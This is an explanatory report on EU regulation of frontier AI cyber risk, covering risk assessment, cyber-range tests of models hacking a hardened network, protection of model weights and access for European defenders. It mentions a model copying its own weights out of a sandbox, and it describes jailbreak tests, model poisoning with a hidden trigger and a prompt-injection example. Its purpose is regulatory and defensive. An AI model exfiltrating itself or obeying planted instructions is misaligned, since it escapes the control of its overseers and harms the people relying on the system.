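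For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur. In one, a criminal gang with no expert hackers might try to hold a hospital to ransom. The gang has to get into the network, gain an administrator's rights, spread from machine to machine and encrypt the patient records before anyone stops it. The company would ask where the gang fails today and whether the model could get it past that point. If the gang can already buy stolen passwords, a model that helps it get in adds little danger, but one that helps it spread through the network could add a lot.

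The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows anything from a verbal rating such as "moderate" to a range of figures. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a major attack that its model makes possible at 1% to 5%, and the damage at EUR 100 million to EUR 1 billion. The expected yearly damage is then between EUR 1 million and EUR 50 million. An estimate this wide can still help the company compare two models or two sets of safeguards, but it is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

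### Tiers, safeguards and the decision to release

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the company sorts models into tiers by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For some risks, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for cyber offence.

OpenAI already has tiers of this kind in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that "Critical" is the top tier and that OpenAI has placed both GPT-6.2 models in it, including its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI uses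 the same scale under the Code, it will have to add a higher tier, since the Code requires one that the model being assessed has not reached.

The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and users who bypass the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

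Safeguards against cyber misuse include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and responses, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The company has to consider how it will distribute the model, because a filter on its own servers doesn't cover copies that people download and run themselves.

A safeguard can be much better than its predecessor and still let many harmful requests through, so a refusal rate alone is not enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, with prompts written to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, GPT-6 Astra would refuse all ten about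 41% of the time (0.915^10), so the attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which could stop an attacker before the tenth attempt.

### The Model Report

The company must explain in a Safety and Security Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used and what could make its explanation wrong. The report must include the results of all relevant evaluations, a description of how the company ran and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check whether a model that failed a hacking task was unable to do it or ran out of time, and it can ask for more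 samples.

The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, one whose abilities testers have drawn out as far as they can. Reporting only the model's refusals does not meet this requirement.

The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it promptly sends an interim version with its main reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore not see the full assessment until the model already has customers. The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report before it releases the model.

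Companies must update the report when the reasons it gives no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or when better test methods appear. A company that plans to make a model more capable must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

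### How testers measure a model's ability to hack

The simplest tests are isolated puzzles. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the puzzle's author hides a piece of text behind a security flaw and the model shows it has exploited the flaw by producing the text. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can easily run hundreds of puzzles and compare models under equal conditions.

The puzzles have become too easy to show differences between the best models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate of 100% on isolated tasks in two areas, attacks on simulated networks and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. But on tasks about avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. A single average over all three areas would have hidden this weakness, which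 matters a great deal to an attacker facing an alert security team. Puzzles also come in manageable pieces with a known solution, whereas an intruder in a real network has to decide what to attack and what to do when an approach fails.

Other tests give the model real software with a known vulnerability and require it to write a working exploit, sometimes after finding the vulnerability itself. These tests are closer to what attackers do, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of older flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the blog of the Italian software company noze, relays results that OpenAI published for this model. The model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memory could explain the gap, or the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% is the better guide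 to what the model would do with a flaw that manufacturers have only just learned about. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model could use one exploit to take control of a whole organisation.

A cyber range is the closest test to a complete attack. It is a simulated network in which the model must find its own way from a starting point to a goal, often in dozens of steps. Ranges are expensive and slow to build, so evaluators have few of them, and each represents only one kind of organisation. Most also lack the staff, customers and old equipment of a real company.

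Unlike the methods above, a "human uplift" study measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. The Code lists these studies among its examples of evaluation methods. The hospital scenario above calls for one because assessors need to know whether a mediocre gang could do more with the model's help.

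### The Zero Energy test

The most demanding published test on a cyber range comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, without human help. In April, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended company network. The designers had deliberately left a route for the model to find in the easier range, but not in Zero Energy.

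Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows computers, one each for corporate work, management, and research and development. Administrators had a special workstation for sensitive tasks, and the machines ran security software and signed or encrypted their internal traffic.

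Each model started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no password for the company's systems. The institute told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research group, and gave it no hints on how to do so. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
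|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines compared that time with the five months it took to build the network, which is a different task from breaking into it. The institute did not publish a time for human attackers on the same range.

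Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate, but it does not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve independent runs about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so a rate below about 78% is unlikely on this network and under these conditions.

How the models got in may matter more than their score, because protecting a network only against known techniques may not stop an attacker that works out new ones. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

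The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. The institute had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines had no patches from September 2026 or later.

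The institute also misconfigured the router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models used these connections to reach protected internal services, including the servers that check passwords, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. In effect, they started with the access of an attacker already inside the network. Thesis9 reports that the institute plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it in the next version.

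The lack of internet access made the task harder because the models could not look anything up. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because models could do better with more money, better supporting software or a human guide.

Irregular's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the institute's. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Zero Energy, for example, had good defences but also an accidental opening. A provider whose risk tier depends on the word "hardened" would have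 to define it before testing. Otherwise, the provider could choose whichever result suited it.

### What Zero Energy would show in a Model Report

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card (its public safety documentation) on 17 November. The institute therefore had its findings in time for a Model Report due at release.

In such a report, the test would mainly help to place the model in a tier. The AI Security Institute believes its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, in particular the condition about new attacks on hardened targets. Because the safeguards were off, the test would also supply half of the comparison that the Code requires, the risk from the model without its protections. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards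 on, as in public use. OpenAI would need other evidence of the risk with safeguards on, such as its refusal tests and attempts by outsiders to defeat the filters.

The test would provide almost no evidence about the probability of harm. The institute did not examine whether the models could avoid detection by a security team, remain in a network for weeks or do damage there, or measure how much they would help a human attacker. It also has not yet run other companies' models on the range, so OpenAI could not use the result to show that its model is more or less dangerous than a competitor's.

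### When a provider needs outside evaluators

The AI Act lets providers choose between internal and independent testing, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Some in industry objected during drafting that the Code should not require what the Act leaves optional.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from the requirement to use outside evaluators. The first applies if a company's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. This suits a smaller version of an existing model, but a model with record scores in hacking could hardly qualify on cyber offence. The second applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company then has to justify this in the Model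 Report and should use a larger safety margin, since it has less evidence about the model.

If outside evaluators take part, the company must explain why it chose them and attach any reports they have made available, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

After release, the company must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company may not take action against evaluators who test in good faith, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

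The Code does not settle how independent an evaluator must be when the company chooses and often pays it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, welcomed the Code as a strong foundation but asked for more detail on external evaluations and more guidance on identifying systemic risks.

### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The Commission responded to part of this problem in the July 2026 Action Plan. It promised to propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code and to clarify what qualifications they need. Clear criteria would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient evaluator or to claim that no qualified one exists.

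The plan's first key action is an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027. Its findings would support both the provider's own risk assessment and the AI Office's supervision. Its work must cover cybersecurity, and the European Commission also mentions biotechnology. The evaluators would warn of new risks early, and exchanges with other specialists would help them improve test methods.

The capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, which checks certain products against legal requirements and certifies those that pass. A manufacturer may be unable to sell such a product without a certificate, but the AI Act has no such certificate for general-purpose models. A good result from the new evaluators would therefore be evidence that a provider could put in its Model Report, and the AI Office could still conclude that the provider had broken the law. A bad result would not by itself keep a model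 off the market.

The Commission said in July that it would launch a dedicated call to set up the capacity, building on existing expertise in the Member States. Its description of the plan gives no budget, staff numbers or host organisation, which will largely determine what the capacity can do. The British institute needed five months, a specialist contractor and help from the national cybersecurity agency to build one range, and two models solved it the first time it was used. An EU body would have to keep building new ranges to test the best models.

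### How far to trust the assessments

The provider writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether to release the model. It also loses money if it decides against release. The Code tries to limit this conflict of interest within the company. A provider can meet the Code's rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The provider must also explain its reasoning to people with no stake in the sale, since the AI Office sees the evidence and the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

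How well this check works depends on the staff who read the reports. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter praised the AI Office's experts but thought there were far too few. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also noted that the British institute had hired leading specialists by recruiting quickly and paying well above normal government salaries. Without similar expertise, the AI Office could check that a Model Report is complete but might not notice that a test was too easy.

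Tests that understate a model's ability are a harder problem, because they can mislead even an honest provider. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. Failing a test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. To address this, the Code requires thorough elicitation, open-ended testing and a safety margin, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. According to Thesis9, the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026, and it had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time. A company that based its margin on expert forecasts from the spring would probably have made it too small.

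Most leading evaluators are outside the EU, and the European Commission considers it urgent to bring some of their expertise into the Union. Their location does not affect the accuracy of their tests, and a signatory must pass on available reports from its evaluators wherever they work, but a foreign government institute chooses which models it examines and when it publishes. An EU authority that relied on the institute's public account of GPT-6.2 Astra would have learned of the Zero Energy result two weeks after OpenAI published the system card. European evaluators with access before release could have told the AI Office sooner. However, the Commission presents the new evaluation capacity as "a European choice" for providers, and the plan does not require them to use it.

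## Protecting the model itself from theft and attack

Most of the safeguards described in a Model Report work only while the provider controls the model. Filters, account monitoring and user vetting run on the provider's servers, so they don't protect weights that a thief has copied to another computer. The copied weights still include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The provider cannot update or withdraw those copies.

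Theft also saves the thief most of the cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. To run the stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the weights may reveal.

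The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. However, RAND cites press reports of leaks at Meta and Mistral, and considers that at least one, and arguably both, irreversibly exposed a leading model of the time. The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence of safety, since most advanced intruders stay hidden for years and, according to national security experts RAND interviewed, the great majority of top state operations never become public.

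### The duty to secure the model

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as data centres. The Act does not define "adequate", but Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. It requires signatories to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A signatory that retires a model without doing either must therefore keep protecting the stored copy.

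The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better one. If open-weight models catch up with the mid-2026 frontier in 2027, as expected in ENISA's paper, the Code could stop requiring protection for many of today's closed models. The wording leaves unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker overall than an open-weight model but better at hacking.

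Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand. Appendix 4 lists the measures for reaching the goal, starting with ordinary security such as multi-factor authentication and regular patching. For the weights, the company must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- control access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged one
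- encrypt stored and transported weights with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip
- decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- where appropriate, use confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine even while working on it.

The company must also authorise each person and program that can access the weights, and review those authorisations at least every six months. It must limit the number of people with direct access, but the Code sets no figure. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

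The Code also gives the example of limiting how fast data can leave a system. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, copying it would take more than 18 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second to customers. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

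To guard against insiders, the Code requires companies to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, and to provide training in recognising threats. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider. Companies must run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it from copying its own weights elsewhere, and must check the training data for tampering.

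Finally, the company has to test its defences. It must hire outside security reviewers if it lacks the expertise itself, stage frequent mock attacks, pay members of the public who find flaws, and test the integrity of its staff. Detection software must cover all networks and devices, and a team must respond to its alerts.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its Model Report. The list includes no measure aimed specifically at suppliers who tamper with hardware or software, although supply-chain attacks are one of RAND's nine categories of ways to steal weights. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, encryption does little against a bribed administrator who is authorized to decrypt the weights.

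### Which attackers the security goal leaves out

RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the attacker definitions.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | Must the Code's security goal cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Yes |
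| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Yes |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Yes |
| SL4 | Leading state group in a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Only if the provider expects it |
| SL5 | Top state in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Only if the provider expects it |

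The Code requires every security goal to cover insiders, non-state outsiders and "other expected threat actors". The last category leaves the provider to decide whether to prepare for foreign intelligence services. A provider whose model could help break into power grids would find it hard to argue that no state wants to steal it.

An earlier draft of the Code seems to have set a stricter minimum for security. *Safety Security Framework*, a template for AI companies, included a commitment to security "meeting at least RAND SL3". According to a later version, *Safety Security Framework* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an older version followed the Code's third draft. The final Code has no such minimum, and providers are only asked to report how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's.

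Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is an example of a published goal. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covers state programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques, so it would not cover a state that designed a new attack for Anthropic's network. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard that protects against theft by states.

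Even SL3 may be ahead of current practice. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought some of the necessary measures could take five years to develop. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American government rules for classified facilities and for shielding equipment against electronic eavesdropping, but a company would still have to build the facilities.

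RAND's categories are also based on the assumption that skill is scarce, but AI models are making skilled attacks cheaper. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network at a median cost of $168, so an amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five attempts. The test conditions favoured the model, but a provider that bases its security goal on the attacker's budget should assume that the same money will buy a more capable attack each year.

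The Code's measures focus on weights, but a spy may prefer to steal the methods used to train them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that these methods are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and employees' memories and can leak in a conversation. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power and skill to apply it, but they could use it to improve every later model they train.

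### Attacks on AI systems

An attacker who cannot steal a model may still be able to make it misbehave. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this danger for high-risk systems, such as one that regulates the pressure in a town's water pipes to prevent bursts. The article's earliest duties start in December 2027.

**Data poisoning** corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker with access to the water company's old sensor records could label the pattern that precedes a burst as normal. The trained system would then ignore that pattern.

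**Model poisoning** corrupts a ready-made component. The developer might build on a free forecasting model whose publisher has trained it to report "normal" whenever a particular sequence of readings appears. Ordinary tests would probably never include that sequence.

An **adversarial input** exploits weaknesses in a trained model. For example, someone who controls one sensor could make the model miss a burst pipe by choosing changes to the readings that are too small for an operator to notice.

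**Prompt injection** hides instructions in material a language model reads. If the water system also processes maintenance reports, a contractor could add a line of white text instructing it to open a valve.

Faults can have the same effects as attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes that an adversary causes from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. A corroded sensor and a sabotaged one may both mislead a water system, but testing the system with random errors is a poor measure of how it handles errors that an attacker has chosen.

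*Article 15* of the law, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. An attack on confidentiality might extract patient records from a medical system's training data.

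Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but its general rule about altering a system's outputs seems broad enough to cover it, and the European Commission's Action Plan lists it among the risks that organisations must assess and mitigate under the AI Act. A greater limitation is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. An office assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies is an obvious target for prompt injection, but it would not normally be high-risk.

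### Why "appropriate" protection is hard to verify

Developers cannot remove a model's vulnerability to prompt injection and verify the repair, as they can with an ordinary software flaw such as a missing check on the length of a name. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is reading as one stream of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. Training the model to ignore suspicious commands and filtering what it reads both reduce the number of successful attacks, but no known defence stops them all.

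A reviewer therefore has to judge a failure rate, and it is hard to show that the rate is low. If testers try 1,000 independent injections and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who sent 1,000 malicious emails to a system with that rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also adapt, so their success rate may be higher than in the test.

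Better evidence comes from what the system can do after an attack succeeds. *Safety by Security*, a statement of principles for AI developers, points out that a successful injection against an agent with access to tools leads to real actions, taken with the agent's permissions. An occasional failure may be tolerable if the water system can only draft a work order for an engineer to approve, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable if the system opened valves itself.

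Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how often attacks on it succeed. A buyer could therefore compare the accuracy of two products without learning how well either resists prompt injection.

### Ways to show compliance

Technical standards could define "appropriate" more precisely. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282. Authorities will presume that a system following the standard meets the parts of Article 15 it covers, but only after the standard is finished and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

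ETSI, a third European standards body, has already published a baseline standard, EN 304 223, for the security of AI models and systems. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), under the code developers should keep an inventory of their assets, check data and inputs, and give confidential training data and weights "proportionate" protection. Companies can use the ETSI standard now, and it covers systems that are not high-risk, but it is voluntary and does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

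Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is another route to compliance for high-risk systems that are also products with digital elements. These requirements become mandatory on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk rules start to apply. Manufacturers can prepare earlier, but many of the Act's detailed standards are also unfinished.

A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 can also create a presumption of compliance with the Article 15 requirements it covers. The first European scheme, EUCC, has operated since February 2025 and suits products such as chips and smart cards. It could certify the chip that stores an encryption key, but not a language model's resistance to a malicious email. The EU has no certification scheme specifically for AI systems. In January 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the certification framework that would speed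 up the development of new schemes.

All four routes concern Article 15. The Code remains the main way to show compliance with the separate duty to protect a systemic-risk model and its infrastructure.

### Checking a provider's security claims

The AI Office is best placed to check a provider's claims because it receives the Model Report, which must describe the security goal, every security measure and how the measures meet the goal. The provider must also attach any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The public sees at most a summary, from which the provider may remove sensitive details. A large customer can ask for more information in its contract.

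*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. A developer could truthfully answer yes after running an easy test, so a reviewer should choose a sample of the controls and ask to see them working rather than rely on documents alone.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Sign that the control exists only on paper |
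|---|---|---|
| "We protect the weights against serious attackers" | A security goal that names the attackers and their resources, including states | The goal promises "industry-leading security" and names nobody |
| "We know where every copy is" | The register, compared with a search of storage systems and backups | The search finds a copy that the register omits |
| "Few people have access" | The current list, the last two six-monthly checks and recent access logs | Former employees remain on the list, or no check has ever removed anyone |
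| "Outside experts test our security" | The scope of the test, the full findings and proof of repairs | The testers could not approach the weights, or serious findings are still open |
| "Our system resists prompt injection" | The number and types of attacks, the success rate and the version tested | The tests predate the current model, or used only a published list of attacks |
| "A hijacked agent can do little harm" | A list of its permissions and a demonstration with a deliberately hijacked agent | It can take a serious action without a person's approval |

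The most informative check on the security of the weights is a mock theft. RAND includes attempts to remove weights among its measures for SL4. The provider creates a dummy file as large as the real weights and protects it in the same way, and outside testers try to copy it without warning the security team. The reviewer then compares how long the team took to stop the transfer with how long a complete copy would take. On the gigabit connection described above, a team that takes an hour to respond is too late.

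## Obtaining access to restricted models for European defenders

A provider that has secured its weights must still decide who may use the model. Some providers allow only vetted users to use their most capable models, an arrangement called structured access. This keeps the models away from most criminals, but also from most hospitals, power companies and public authorities. ENISA was among those without access when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and it gained access five months later.

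### How ENISA obtained Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and said it could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than most human experts. The company started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model for defence, instead of releasing it to the public. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among roughly 50 initial partners. The partners searched their own code and soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

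The EU asked for access from the start. On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the model, which Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen the same month. They called for ENISA to get the model and warned that EU rules were not ready for such tools.

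Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission over the weekend of 30 and 31 May that it would let ENISA join Glasswing. On 2 June the company announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that these countries included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. European organisations were therefore joining the programme while ENISA was still discussing terms.

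Anthropic had just given selected partners a newer version, Mythos 5, and released Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, to the public. The US Department of Commerce then issued an order barring foreign nationals from using the models, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended both worldwide. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the order came three days after Fable 5's release and that the government cited a claimed jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Virkkunen replied on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

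The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that this restored global access to the models, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations.

On 10 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The confirmation came 101 days after the first press report of the offer. The US suspension covers 18 of those days, so it cannot explain most of the wait, although continued limits on Mythos 5 after June may have contributed to the delay.

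### An offer, an agreement and working access

Several publications reported that ENISA had the model well before September. They seem to have used "access" for three successive stages: Anthropic offering the model, the two sides agreeing on conditions, and, only after both, ENISA's staff being able to log in and run it.

Bloomberg reported on 1 June that Anthropic had offered ENISA access. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, quotes an ENISA source who said that access had "not yet been confirmed", and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who said that the agency had no active access. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, dates a negotiated agreement on Mythos 5 to early June. The Next Web says only that Anthropic agreed "in principle"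 that month.

The remaining reports are harder to reconcile. On 17 June CEPS listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared Mythos, but Mythos 5 was switched off at the time under the US order. In July Bertuzzi wrote that ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing. Both may have counted admission to the programme as access, or ENISA may have had limited use of the earlier Preview version. The Commission's September statement is the earliest official confirmation that anyone at ENISA was running the model, but it gives no start date. The safest reading is an offer at the end of May, an agreement in principle in June and working access by 10 September.

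The difference matters to anyone who judges how prepared Europe was over the summer. An agency with an offer cannot scan anything.

### GPT-6 Astra in about a week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA received it within about a week. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports Regnier's statement that the agency had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Mythos 5.

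Comparing OpenAI's one week with Anthropic's five months makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. OpenAI's talks with the EU began no later than May, when George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led them for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer a new model and began contacting Member States. By September the two sides presumably had working arrangements they could reuse. OpenAI had also put GPT-6 Astra on the market, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. A company that already sells a model has less to negotiate, unless ENISA wants a version with fewer safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which version ENISA received.

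Even so, the contrast suggests that a standing relationship saves a lot of time. Much of the work in the Mythos case concerned conditions that would apply to any model, such as who may log in and where the results go. If ENISA and a provider settle these once, they need to discuss only what is new about the next release.

Both companies gave access voluntarily. The Commission did not obtain either model under the AI Act, although since 2 August Article 92 had allowed it to demand access for its own evaluations. Article 55 sets duties for providers and does not entitle any authority to a model, though The Next Web presents ENISA's testing as an early example of that article in operation. The Commission has not said whether its new powers, or the pressure from the Parliament, influenced Anthropic.

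A provider may share more under a voluntary arrangement than it would with a regulator that can fine it. Bertuzzi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred to have their models evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power. However, the provider can set the terms of a voluntary arrangement and end it.

### What the two sides bargained over

Neither side has published the terms, but press reports identify four points of negotiation or restriction.

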